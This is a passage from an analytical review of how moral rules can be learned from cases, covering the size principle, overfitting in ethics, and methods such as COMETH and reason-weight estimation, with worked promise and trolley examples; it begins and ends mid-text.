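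Their method has a language model turn such explanations into general principles, cluster them, and summarise the five most central principles in each cluster. It also adds principles from people's statements about how AI should behave in general. Choices between answers rarely involve a principle that chatbots already follow, such as not producing vile content, so a list based only on choices will tend to omit it. For the general statements, the clustering is also meant to keep groups with different values represented.

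In a survey, people preferred the resulting list to one from Inverse Constitutional AI, both for themselves and for wide use, and considered it more morally grounded. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the new list also included the general principles, which may have made it sound more moral. People's approval of a list is also weak evidence that it explains their choices. Their written reasons are better evidence, though people can misreport their motives, especially embarrassing ones.

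### Wording and norms

A rule may also follow the wording of the cases and miss the norm behind them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* with the situations "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed". The descriptions have almost nothing in common, but annotators put both under the subversion of authority, one of the *moral foundations*, which are broad kinds of moral concern that psychologists use to classify norms.

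The researchers trained BERT, a small and now old language model, on 7,500 examples labelled with their moral foundation. It did much worse on new examples than on its training examples, and the gap was far wider than when it learned to classify sentiment as positive or negative. In a further test, they reduced the foundations to two categories and increased the training set in steps from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. Accuracy on sentiment approached 100%, but accuracy on the moral categories improved only slightly in one collection and not at all in the other.

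They also trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write a rule of thumb for a situation, such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs." Mistral did better when it had to name the moral foundation before writing the rule. In one collection, the word overlap between its rules and rules written by people rose from 0.23 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues looked for the ten training situations that contributed most to each new answer. They judged this by how closely the model's internal representation of a training situation matched that of the new one, and by how well the model had learned it. They reasoned that if the model had grasped the norm, these ten should fall under the same foundation as the new situation. Naming the foundation first mostly did not increase the share that did so. Liu and colleagues conclude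 that the models still generalise from similar uses of language, which limits what they can learn about morality from labelled cases.

The last test is less convincing than the first two. When the researchers applied it to sentiment, only about half of the supporting examples had the right label, although language models classify sentiment very well. A low share therefore does not prove that a model has failed to learn the category. Some of the labels are also debatable, since many people would object to the birthday incident because it is cruel. The study left out situations that involve more than one foundation, and its models are far weaker than current ones. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that simple linear tests can identify moral foundations from a model's internal activity, but also that there are gaps between the principles models state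 and their judgements of particular cases.

Liu and colleagues studied models trained on cases, so their results do not directly measure how well a model applies a written rule. Anyone who extracts such a rule can test whether a model applies it properly by rewording the cases. For example, Anna might tell Ben, "I'll be outside yours at eight with the car," without using the word "promise." If she then takes the paid shift, a model that applies the rule about promises properly should still classify her action as wrong.

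## Narrow rules, broad rules and new cases

The eight promise cases fit the rule that breaking a promise is wrong if and only if there is neither an emergency nor a release. They also fit a narrower rule, wrong ⇔ ¬E ∧ ¬R ∧ (S ∨ D), which adds the condition that Anna gains by breaking the promise or Ben relied on it. All three wrong cases meet this condition, so the narrower rule still counts them as wrong.

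The broad rule prohibits four of the sixteen combinations (0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011). The narrow rule prohibits the same combinations except 0000, in which Anna stays away on a whim and gains nothing, and Ben had booked a taxi anyway.

### Asking about the right case

Another clear example would not help us choose between the two rules. Suppose we ask people about 1111, in which Ben was counting on the lift but lets Anna off, and she rushes a neighbour to hospital and gets paid for it. They will presumably answer "permissible", which is the verdict both rules give. The same is true of every combination except 0000, where either answer eliminates one of the rules.

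This advantage depends on having these two rules in mind. The table fits 256 rules, and a verdict on any of the eight missing combinations eliminates half of them. But a verdict of "permissible" on 1111 would eliminate only rules that condemn Anna for going to an emergency after Ben has released her, and hardly anyone believed such a rule in the first place.

Unfortunately, 0000 is also a hard case. Scanlon's principle makes Anna's conduct wrong, since she has neither a special justification nor Ben's consent. Someone who objects to broken promises because they are selfish or let people down may find nothing to condemn. Cases that separate plausible rules are often unclear because people inclined towards different rules will judge them differently.

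Some cases are both clear and useful. If the table did not include 0001, in which Anna leaves Ben waiting on a whim, the remaining seven cases would also fit the rule that breaking a promise is wrong only if she gains by it. Nearly everyone will condemn her in 0001, so that case excludes a rule someone might really hold. People who collect cases only for their clarity may miss cases like this unless they first think of rival rules and then look for a clear case on which those rules differ.

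The choice between the rules affects a method's *accuracy*, the share of its verdicts that are right, but not its coverage. The table assumes that both rules are right about the fifteen combinations on which they agree.

| Method | Verdicts returned (of 16) | Right if 0000 is wrong | Right if 0000 is permissible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look the case up among the original eight | 8 | 8 | 8 |
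| Apply the broad rule | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Apply the narrow rule | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Answer only where both rules agree | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The last method decides slightly fewer cases in order to avoid guessing. Someone who waited for all 256 rules to agree could decide only the original eight cases, by looking them up.

A rule can easily cover every case. The rule "breaking a promise is never wrong" does, and so does GenEth's driving rule, which often ranks each of two actions above the other. Accuracy in practice also depends on how often each kind of case comes up. If three in ten broken promises were harmless whims like 0000, a rule that misjudged only these would be right just 70% of the time, even though it was right about fifteen of the sixteen combinations.

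### The size principle

Statistics gives a reason to prefer the narrower of two rules, at least in some circumstances. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of a friend who has several dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it twelve times and always gets less than 6. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided one is the best guess. A particular sequence of twelve such numbers has a probability of (1/6)¹² with six sides and (1/10)¹² with ten, so it is about 459 times as likely with the six-sided die.

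Under the *size principle*, if one hypothesis allows only some of the outcomes that another allows, it gains support over the other with every outcome that fits both. Psychologists apply this to rules by treating each example of a violation as an independent random draw from the kinds of act the rule forbids. If each kind is equally likely to be drawn, the probability of n examples is (1/size)ⁿ, where size is the number of kinds the rule forbids.

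Suppose a child at a nursery is working out what the teacher forbids. The narrow rule forbids only hitting, kicking, biting and pushing. The broad rule forbids letting anyone get hurt, which covers those four kinds of act and eight others, such as leaving toys on the stairs. The teacher has scolded three children so far, one for hitting, one for biting and one for pushing.

1. Under the narrow rule, the probability of these examples is (1/4)³ = 1/64.
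2. Under the broad rule, it is (1/12)³ = 1/1,728.
3. The examples are therefore 27 times as likely under the narrow rule.
4. If the child began by thinking the broad rule nine times as probable as the narrow one, the odds on the narrow rule change from 1 to 9 to 27 to 9, or 3 to 1. Its probability rises from 10% to 75%.

A fourth example of the same sort would make the odds 9 to 1. A single scolding for toys on the stairs would eliminate the narrow rule.

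Adding a condition to a rule narrows it in the same way. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously*, a paper on language learning, gives the formula for made-up words of three syllables. With ten syllables to choose from, 100 words end in "di" and 100 begin with the same syllable twice, but only ten do both. A word that does both is therefore ten times as likely under the combined rule as under either rule alone.

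The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of the violations. Under the broad rule, such a sample would include scoldings for toys on the stairs as often as scoldings for biting, so their absence would be a suspicious coincidence. But the teacher may pick the most obvious violations to teach with, in which case she would choose hitting and biting under either rule. The ratio would then be 1 instead of 27, and the odds would stay at 1 to 9.

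Paradigm cases are examples of this second kind, because casuists pick them for clarity. A learner who applies the size principle to them will probably form rules that are too narrow. Someone who had heard only about unprovoked murders might conclude that killing is wrong only when it is done out of malice, so killing someone by driving drunk is permissible.

The promise table has the same problem. If its three wrong cases were a random sample of wrongs, they would favour the narrow rule by (4/3)³, or about 2.4 to 1, but they were invented to show how the features work. The narrow rule also covers only the three combinations already marked as wrong in the table, so a learner who adopts it does not judge anything new to be wrong. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) point out in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that learners never generalise when every possible rule starts out equally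 probable. Learners can generalise only if they start with some preference for broader rules.

### What people infer from violations

Many people think causing harm is worse than letting it happen. Some psychologists trace such distinctions to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar like the one the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed for language. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argued that the size principle can explain them instead. A rule against causing an outcome is narrower than a rule against causing or allowing it. If children hear almost entirely about things people did, they have reason to infer the narrower rule.

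*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post written in reply, describes the experiments, in which participants learned a rule from examples of violations and then judged further cases. When every example showed someone causing a bad outcome, participants extended the rule to other acts and outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome. They counted such failures as violations only if the examples had included some.

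Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough for participants to infer a rule that concerns only acts. This is a problem for the size principle, because one example is only weak evidence for a narrow rule. In the nursery case, one example would be only three times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have noticed that most of the rules they know concern acts, so they expect the next one to as well. They call this kind of general expectation about rules an *overhypothesis*, and offer it as an alternative to an innate bias.

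Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly by varying the size of the group that the examples came from. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, some "Hibbles" and the others "Glerks". About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group and labelled each one "against the rule". The adults then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

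If the four offenders come from a small group, it is a striking coincidence that none belongs to the larger one, so the rule probably applies only to the small group. The table compares the adults' judgements with predictions for a learner who initially considers the narrow and broad rules equally probable.

| Share of islanders in the offenders' group | How strongly four examples favour the narrow rule | Predicted chance of extending the rule to the other group | Judgements that did so |
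| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 625 to 1 | Under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

The adults' judgements shifted in the predicted direction, but they were much more willing to extend the rule than the formula predicts. The researchers repeated the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children. When the offenders came from the 20% minority, seven- and eight-year-olds extended the rule in 38% of judgements, and five- and six-year-olds in 66%. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone.

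However, no single starting bias fits all three rows of the table. If we treat the share of judgements as a degree of belief, the adults would have needed starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the broad rule to match the first row, 10 to 1 for the second and 2 to 1 for the third. They seem to have given the coincidence less weight than the formula does, perhaps because they doubted that the four offenders were a random sample.

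The experiment also suggests how a child in the town that tolerates broken promises to foreigners could learn the exception without being prejudiced. If foreigners are common there, but adults scold people only for breaking promises to one another, she can reasonably infer that the adults follow the narrow rule, even though that rule is a poor guide to what is right. May makes this objection to Nichols's theory in general, since the learner's evidence in that theory is mostly what parents or society count as a violation.

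May also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning has to explain the broad rules against them too. He doubts that examples explain how adults change their minds. American attitudes towards gay people improved in every age group within a few decades. May thinks this happened largely because people already loved a child or friend who then came out, and they could not reconcile that love with their old opinion. People who changed their minds this way resemble a casuist giving up one of two conflicting verdicts more than a learner counting violations.

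*Learning social rules* objects that learning a rule is different from asking what it is for. Someone who knows the purpose of a law can recognise a loophole as a fault in it, no matter how many examples the law fits. It is hard to think of a purpose for voting rights that would apply to men and not to women. On this view, people should extend a moral rule to all the cases its purpose covers, including cases beyond the examples they have been shown.

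The purpose of promising can help us choose between the promise rules, although people disagree about that purpose as well. If promises exist to protect people's plans, Anna does no wrong in 0000, because Ben's plans were safe. But if they exist to give the person who receives a promise a say over what the promiser does, Anna wrongs Ben whether or not he has a taxi.

### Corrections and consequences

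People can also learn a rule from being told whether their own choices are right. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), kidnappers hold two groups of strangers and will release whichever group the participant chooses. Each group was represented by a picture of a die with small human figures inside its spots. Both dice always showed the same number of people, but one had fewer spots with more people in each.

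Some participants were told "correct" when they saved the group on the die with fewer spots, and others when they saved the group on the die with more. Neither rule has any moral point, so nobody knew it beforehand. After 30 choices with feedback, the participants made 20 without it. Those who learned the "fewer spots" rule followed it in 94% of choices during training and 97% afterwards.

A second experiment, with 240 people, used the same training but then made the groups unequal in size. The table shows how often participants saved the larger group.

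| Training | Larger group has fewer spots | Larger group has more spots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Fewer spots" is correct | 96% | 67% |
| "More spots" is correct | 66% | 97% |
| No feedback | 89% | 85% |

When the learned rule conflicted with saving more people, participants mostly saved the larger group. The study concludes that they gave up the rule to save as many lives as possible. But two rules fit all 30 training choices: "save the group with fewer spots" and "save the group with fewer spots if the numbers are equal". Participants who saved the larger group may have learned the second, narrower rule, since the training never showed them which choice was right when the groups were unequal.

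The training still had an effect. Participants with a conflicting rule saved the larger group less often than people who had received no feedback, and those who had followed the rule most consistently in training saved the larger group least often afterwards. This correlation suggests that the best learners were the least likely to switch, although *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* treats it as a sign of switching.

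*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. People faced a series of 13 realistic dilemmas and read what happened after each decision. In each dilemma, a moral rule favoured one choice and a simple weighing of costs and benefits favoured the other. In the first experiment, the share choosing the option favoured by costs and benefits rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last when that option always turned out well. It fell from 56% to 44% when following the rule always turned out well.

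Many participants learned which decision method to trust, not just which acts to avoid, and this carried over to real decisions about donations. The results show that people treat consequences, as well as other people's verdicts, as evidence about a rule. Because the researchers wrote the outcomes, we can't infer from the results whether rules or calculations work better in real life.

### Overfitting in moral philosophy

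Philosophers test their principles against cases too, and usually revise a principle when it gives the wrong verdict on one. Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, argues that this habit can make moral theories worse. Her argument has five main premises:

1. Philosophers can build moral *models*. A model takes a description of a case and returns a prediction about what is right or wrong. A moral law, by contrast, has no exceptions and, on the usual view, helps to make acts right or wrong. Biologists have no exceptionless law of cell membranes, but they have a model that predicts what can get through one.
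2. A good moral model predicts accurately in cases that nobody used to build it.
3. Scientists know that a model tends to predict worse if they keep adding parameters until it fits every data point. Moral models are similar enough for the same to be true of them.
4. Philosophers keep revising their theories to fit verdicts on increasingly complicated cases, and have no accepted safeguard against overfitting.
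5. Some of those verdicts are surely mistaken, and nobody can reliably pick out which.

Powers concludes that moral philosophers run a serious risk of overfitting and should be more selective about the cases they fit. The third premise is the most open to doubt. A weather forecaster can check a prediction by looking at the sky, but a philosopher who predicts that an act is wrong can usually check this only against more moral verdicts. Powers acknowledges this difference but sets aside the question of how anyone could check a moral prediction against the facts.

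Powers's main historical example is Kant, who held that we must treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means. That principle does not distinguish between men and women, yet Kant also accepted the husband's superiority in marriage. Powers describes this combination as a model with an extra parameter, which someone might add to fit the common opinion of the time that such marriages were fine. She does not claim that Kant reasoned this way.

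She finds four faults in such a model. The extra parameter is ad hoc. Parameters like it could fit any verdict at all, so fitting this one is no achievement. The model also makes other false predictions, for example that unequal pay for women is acceptable. Finally, it hides the bad verdict, whereas a more rigid principle would have conflicted with that verdict and given Kant a reason to reconsider.

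This looks more like a problem of bad verdicts than of overfitting. In statistics, an overfitted model does worse on new data from the same source. Kant's neighbours would probably have kept approving of the husband's authority, so the extra parameter would have predicted their next verdicts well. An exception for foreigners would probably have done the same in the prejudiced town. Powers herself says that overfitting is not the only problem with the model.

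Trolley cases are a better example. In the standard case, a bystander saves five people by switching the trolley, and in the case Powers calls Bridge, someone pushes a man in front of it. Powers reports that the index of a 2022 book by the philosopher Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem", many of them with variations. Whenever a principle implies an unwelcome verdict on one of these cases, philosophers are tempted to add another condition to it.

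Scientists often guard against overfitting with a *holdout test*, in which they build a model without some of the data and then check the model against that data. Powers doubts that this would work in ethics because it isn't clear which cases to hold back or whether we have enough good ones to spare. She also doesn't think it helps to look at which verdict most models give, because good models tend to give the same verdict on easy cases and differ on the ones we want to settle.

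The shortage of cases may matter less than she suggests, because we can test a method by holding back one case at a time. If we hide each promise case in turn and look for the shortest list of conditions that fits the other seven, we get "no emergency and no release" every time, and it gives the right verdict on the hidden case. A method that condemns only combinations it has already seen condemned misjudges all three cases of wrongdoing and scores five out of eight. The test therefore reveals the weakness of memorising cases, but it measures only agreement with the labels and does not help with 0000, which has no verdict to hold back.

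### Which cases to fit

Powers would rather screen the cases themselves. She proposes two requirements on their descriptions: a simple rule should be able to generate the cases, and the cases should all call for the same kind of evaluation. She doesn't screen them by verdict because counting only correct verdicts would amount to telling philosophers to get better at ethics. Ignoring intuitive verdicts altogether seems too extreme to her.

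Her example is the *Gettier case*, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. When she explains the idea to students, they nearly always produce good cases of their own within five minutes, which suggests that the cases share a structure. Similarly, "someone can harm one person to save many" generates both the standard trolley case and Bridge, so a model of such choices should fit both.

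Powers is less sure about Kamm's Tractor Cases. In both, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the trolley will hit one person if the bystander turns it. In the first case, that person's body stops the tractor. In the second, the tractor stops because the trolley presses a switch as it turns, not because it hits the person. Powers thinks that generating these cases might require a more complicated rule. If a model of harming one to save many produces a bad verdict on them, it may be better to conclude that the model shouldn't have been applied to them than to revise it. Someone looking for a moral law can't do this, because a law has to cover every case.

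The proposal sensibly gives up coverage to protect accuracy, but it is difficult to apply. "Someone can harm one person to save many" seems to describe the Tractor Cases well. Powers admits that she has no test for when a generating rule is too complicated, and that some cases like these may be important for other reasons. The Tractor Cases are close to a matched pair, since they differ mainly in whether hitting the person helps to save the five. Removing them because they are strange also removes a way to find out whether that difference matters.

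The requirements would not have ruled out Kant's mistake either. "A husband has authority over his wife" is a simple rule for generating cases, and all of them call for moral evaluation. The mistake was in the verdict on those cases, so we still need to ask who the judges were and what they stood to gain.

### Does simplicity count as evidence?

The economist Robin Hanson instead argues, in *Why health is not special* (2002), that the more error we expect in our moral intuitions, the simpler the moral principles we should prefer. He compares these principles to curves through data points. He thinks distrusting a broad set of intuitions might even lead us to a principle as simple as utilitarianism, though it need not.

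Suppose someone who holds a reliance theory changes the verdict on promise case 0010 to "permissible". The shorter rule, about emergency and release, now gets one case wrong, while the longer rule, which also requires reliance, fits all eight. If any given verdict has a chance e of being mistaken, the verdicts are (1 − e)/e times as likely under the longer rule as under the shorter one. Suppose also that we initially thought the shorter rule ten times as probable as the longer one.

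| Chance that a verdict is mistaken | How strongly the verdicts favour the longer rule | Odds after counting the verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | About 10 to 1 for the longer rule |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 for the shorter rule |

If the error rate is above about 9%, we should suspect the verdict on 0010 before we give up the shorter rule. But even at an error rate of 20%, two independent verdicts against the shorter rule would favour the longer one by 16 to 1, which is enough to overcome the initial preference for the shorter rule. The verdicts need to be independent because ten verdicts from people who share a prejudice may provide little more evidence than one.

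Hanson's argument does not explain why a simpler principle should be more probable to begin with. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* offers a reason. Suppose morality consists of many separate duties with nothing in common. If there are n possible duties, each of which may or may not exist, there are 2ⁿ possible moralities. Suppose instead that acts are wrong because of a single feature, such as causing suffering. If any one of m features might be the one that matters, there are only m possible moralities. With ten duties and twenty features, the morality we seem to observe has a probability of 1 in 1,024 on the first view and 1 in 20 on the second, so observing it favours the simple view by about 51 to 1.

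The same reasoning underlies the size principle, which favoured the narrow nursery rule because it left fewer kinds of act to be scolded for. Here it favours the simple theory because that theory leaves fewer ways for morality to turn out. But the figure of 1 in 1,024 assumes that each duty was as likely to be absent as present. W. D. Ross, who believed in several separate duties, could reply that a duty not to injure people was always more likely to be present than absent.

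Zhao accepts that the conclusion also depends on how much we trust our verdicts and whether we expected morality to be simple. His argument assumes that there are moral truths for a theory to match, even if they depend on human attitudes. Without such truths, he thinks we may not be justified in letting simplicity override our verdicts.

Powers accepts simplicity only as a tiebreaker between models that are equal in every other relevant respect. A more complicated model might explain more or capture more cases, and she sees no obvious way to weigh such advantages against complexity. Others deny that simplicity is a virtue in itself. On one version of this view, a moral theory should be modest, coherent, unifying and good at prediction, and being short does not in itself make it better.

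These views differ on how to choose between the two rules at the start of this section, which both fit all eight cases and give a verdict on all sixteen combinations. If there is a truth about promises, Zhao's argument gives some reason to think the shorter rule is more likely to match it. Powers could use the rule's shortness to break the tie if nothing else separates the two. Someone who gives simplicity no weight has no reason yet to prefer either rule, and will have to ask people about 0000 or work out what promises are for.

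## Finding out which features carry moral weight

People who disagree about 0000 disagree about whether gain and reliance matter. One way to find out whether they matter is to compare matched pairs. The promise table contains eight, two for each feature.

| Feature | Wrong cases with it | Wrong cases without it | Matched pairs | Does the verdict change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 0011 and 1011; 0001 and 1001 | Yes, in both |
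| Release | 0 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 0010 and 0110; 0001 and 0101 | Yes, in both |
| Gain | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0011 and 0001; 1011 and 1001 | No |
| Reliance | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0011 and 0010; 1001 and 1000 | No |

Whether Anna gains doesn't affect the verdict in these cases, but counting verdicts alone would suggest that gain doubles the chance that she does wrong, from a quarter to a half. This happens because she has an excuse less often when she gains. Two of the four cases with gain include an emergency or a release, compared with three of the four without gain. The three cases with no excuse are all wrong and the other five are not, whether she gains or not. Statisticians call this *confounding*: a feature seems to matter because it tends to occur with, or without, another feature that does. Real cases of broken promises would probably show it too, since people with a good excuse seldom make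 money from breaking a promise.

A researcher who chooses the cases can prevent this by using all sixteen combinations, so that each feature occurs equally often with every combination of the others. Two of the eight cases with gain are then wrong under the sparse rule, as are two of the eight without it. She could also use only the eight combinations that contain an even number of 1s (0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111), in which one in four cases is wrong both with gain and without it. Using fewer cases helps when there are twenty features. But any two of these eight cases differ in at least two features, so the set contains no matched pairs and she has to rely on averages.

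Matched pairs can also mislead. In both of the gain pairs, Ben was relying on the lift. Under the narrow rule, gain matters only when he isn't relying on it, so these pairs would give the same result whichever rule is right. The pair that would distinguish the rules is 0010 and 0000, but nobody has settled case 0000.

It is also hard to change only one thing. Going from 0011 to 0001 removes the money, but it also replaces the paid shift with a whim. Some readers may think that a shift is at least a reason for staying away, while a whim shows contempt for Ben. If gain and contempt both make the act worse, removing one and adding the other could cancel out, and gain would appear not to matter. Having Anna work the same shift unpaid would not solve the problem, because then she would be doing somebody a favour.

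### Starting from the spread of verdicts

Most stories that people judge do not come in matched pairs. COMETH, the system presented in *Morality is Contextual*, groups stories by how people judged them to find the relevant features.

Its designers wrote 300 short stories with the help of GPT-4, 50 for each of six kinds of act: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to comfort someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. They based them on dilemmas chosen for being ambiguous. The 101 participants, most of them Spanish or French, each read 50 stories and answered "blame", "neutral" or "support", which gives about 17 verdicts per story. COMETH then works as follows:

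1. A language model reduces each story to its main act, and a clustering program sorts the acts into the six kinds.
2. Within each kind, COMETH takes the stories one at a time and compares the spread of verdicts on each with the average spread in every existing cluster. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D = Σ P(r) log(P(r)/Q(r)), where P(r) is the share of the story's judges who gave verdict r and Q(r) is the share in the cluster. If the smallest divergence is below 0.12, the story joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one.
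3. After each addition, COMETH compares the clusters with one another. It merges two if their average divergence from their combined distribution, in which the larger cluster counts for more, is below 0.03.
4. A language model reads the finished clusters and writes five short descriptive features for each, such as "Consent expressed by the victim". It must avoid moral words like "justified".
5. The model checks every story for every feature and answers yes or no.
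6. The program learns a weight for each feature, so that stories score highest for the clusters they belong to. To judge a story, it predicts the cluster from the features and returns that cluster's most common verdict.

Suppose a cluster averages 60% support, 30% neutral and 10% blame. A story with a split of 50%, 30% and 20% has a divergence of about 0.05 and joins the cluster. A story with a split of 30%, 30% and 40% has a divergence of about 0.35 and has to go in another cluster. Comparing the full split of responses separates a story that 40% of people condemn from one that 80% condemn, while a simpler clustering method often put such stories together.

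The euthanasia stories formed four clusters. Stories with the feature "explicit consent only" tended to go into the fourth, where support was the most common verdict.

But the weight on consent comes from stories that differ in many ways, so it has the same weakness as the count of cases with gain. If the stories with consent also tend to involve a doctor and a dying patient, the weight may partly reflect those features. In one of the example stories, a nurse gives lethal medication to a terminally ill patient who has consented. A better test would be to ask other people about the same nurse and patient without the consent.

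The clusters may also be less reliable than they look. The designers chose the two thresholds using artificial data with 1,000 verdicts in each sample, whereas a real story had about 17. If a story's 17 judges came from a population whose verdicts exactly matched a cluster's average, chance alone would push the divergence above 0.12 with a probability of about e^(−17 × 0.12), or 13%, by a standard approximation. Roughly one such story in eight would therefore be left out of the cluster it belongs to.

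### How well the features predict

COMETH's answers matched the majority verdict on about 60% of stories on average, while the same language models matched it on about 30% when they judged the stories directly. Guessing evenly among three labels would match 33%, so the 30% figure is a very low baseline. That figure also seems to count unusable answers as wrong. Llama-8B, one of the three models, gave no usable answer on 20% to 55% of stories, depending on the wording of the question.

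Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest of the three, always gave a usable answer. It matched the majority on 45% of stories when asked directly and on 59% as part of COMETH. All three models are small by current standards. Averaging Qwen's results over the different prompts gives this breakdown:

| Kind of act | Qwen asked directly | COMETH using Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
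| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to comfort | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |

COMETH did much better on three kinds of act and worse on the other three. Its results on lying are close to guessing. *Morality is Contextual* does not compare COMETH with a program that always returns the most common verdict for each kind of act, which would be a fairer comparison. COMETH had also learned from these participants' verdicts, which the models that answered directly did not have.

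A more serious problem is that the test stories were kept out of only one step, the fitting of the weights. The designers held back two of the 50 stories about an act at a time and trained the program on the other 48. But according to the appendix, they formed the clusters and had the language model write the features before this split, and it mentions no step that excluded the held-back stories. The verdicts on the test stories therefore helped determine the clusters, and the language model had already been given those stories when it wrote the features.

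This probably inflates the 60%, though only repeating the test would show by how much. Features for stealing such as "Bicycle for transport", "Snacks from cafeteria" and "Toys from peers" support this suspicion, because they look like descriptions of single stories. Such a feature can help the program place a story whose verdicts it has already used, but is unlikely to help with a new story about theft.

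### Estimating the weight of a reason

A weight in COMETH measures how well a feature sorts stories into clusters. Philosophers usually take the weight of a reason to be how strongly it counts for or against an act. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit try to estimate such weights from cases with known verdicts.

In one example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece is looking at it. She stole a toy earlier that day but regrets it. Your mother sees her face and releases you from the promise.

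| Fact | What it does | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You promised | Counts for eating the cake | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | Counts for eating the cake | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | Counts for giving it to her | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | Counts for giving it to her | 2 |
| She stole a toy | Counts against giving it to her | 3 |
| She regrets the theft | Weakens the reason about the theft | 2 |
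| Your mother releases you | Cancels the reason about the promise | 3 |

The simplest way of combining these gives eating the cake a score of 0 + 2 = 2 and giving it away a score of 3 + 2 − (3 − 2) = 4, so you should give it to your niece. Without the release, eating it would also score 4, and either choice would be permissible.

The release is an *undercutter*, a fact that cancels a reason. Ordinary weights could give the same verdicts on Anna and Ben if the promise counted 1 against staying at home and Ben's release counted 2 in favour. But suppose Ben's mother was going to share the car to a hospital appointment, and her need also counts 1 against staying at home. With ordinary weights, the release balances both reasons and Anna may stay at home. If the release only cancels the promise, the mother's need still counts, which seems right.

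Alcaraz and colleagues assume that somebody has already drawn up the list of facts and decided what each one does, so their program only has to find the weights. It uses a *genetic algorithm*, a search modelled on natural selection. The program starts with ten sets of weights, each between 0 and 5, and scores each set by the number of training cases it gets right. It then keeps the better sets, makes new ones by combining parts of old ones, changes a few weights at random and repeats the process 100 times.

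They tested it on artificial cases, with 200 for training and 300 for checking. The estimated weights gave the right answer in about 90% of new cases when there were 50 facts, and in more than 80% when there were 100. But giving every fact the same weight gave the right answer in 62% to 73% of cases, depending on how the program combined the weights. With each method of combining them, estimating the weights added 22 to 28 percentage points. Most of the success came from knowing which facts support, oppose, weaken or cancel which others, information the program had from the start.

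Accuracy stayed above 90% even when the researchers gave each training answer a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one. They take this to suggest that the method could cope with real data. But random errors are easier to handle than shared prejudices, because they don't favour any particular wrong set of weights. If 40% of the labels came from people with the same prejudice, a set of weights that included it would score well. The artificial cases also came from a rule of exactly the form the program assumes, and nobody knows whether people's moral verdicts follow a rule of that form.

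### Simple rules for giving out kidneys

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) analysed two earlier experiments in which 55 people repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The first experiment described each patient by number of dependents, years of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and number of crimes committed. The second used a different set of features, including time on the waiting list and obesity.

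In interviews, people had described simple methods for such choices. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and some just counted the features in favour of each patient. Cousins and colleagues therefore model each person separately in two stages. First the person *edits* each feature, for instance by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some". Then she adds up the results and compares the patients. The probability of choosing patient a over patient b is

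σ(Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)]),

where hᵢ is the editing rule for feature i and σ turns the total into a probability. They prove that choices must have this form under four conditions. The order of presentation must not matter. The probabilities for a against b and b against c must determine the one for a against c. Every probability must be possible for some pair. Finally, the joint effect of changing two features must follow from their separate effects. If the last condition fails, their model can let one feature alter the editing rules for others.

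One participant's choices could only be fitted with this extra freedom. In her model, years of life gained count only if the patient has no dependents, the step from no dependents to one matters much more than the step from one to two, and past crimes hardly count. The table shows the share of unseen choices that each model predicted correctly. The simulated people are programs that follow rules like those from the interviews.

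| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Simulated people | This participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weights (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% | 76% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% | 70% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% | 78% |

Fixed weights did almost as well as editing rules for the real participants, so these scores give little reason to believe that people edit features as the model describes. The simulated people are better evidence. One of them gave a point for having dependents and another for waiting more than six years, and the two-stage model recovered both cut-offs, so it can find such rules when they exist. To test whether the participant ignores years of life gained when a patient has dependents, researchers could ask her to choose between two patients who each have one dependent and differ only in the years they would gain.

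Some of the wrong predictions may result from how people choose rather than from flaws in the models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that people often disagree and hesitate about such choices even in carefully controlled experiments. A person who has to pick one of two patients may choose almost at random.

### Whether the weights add up

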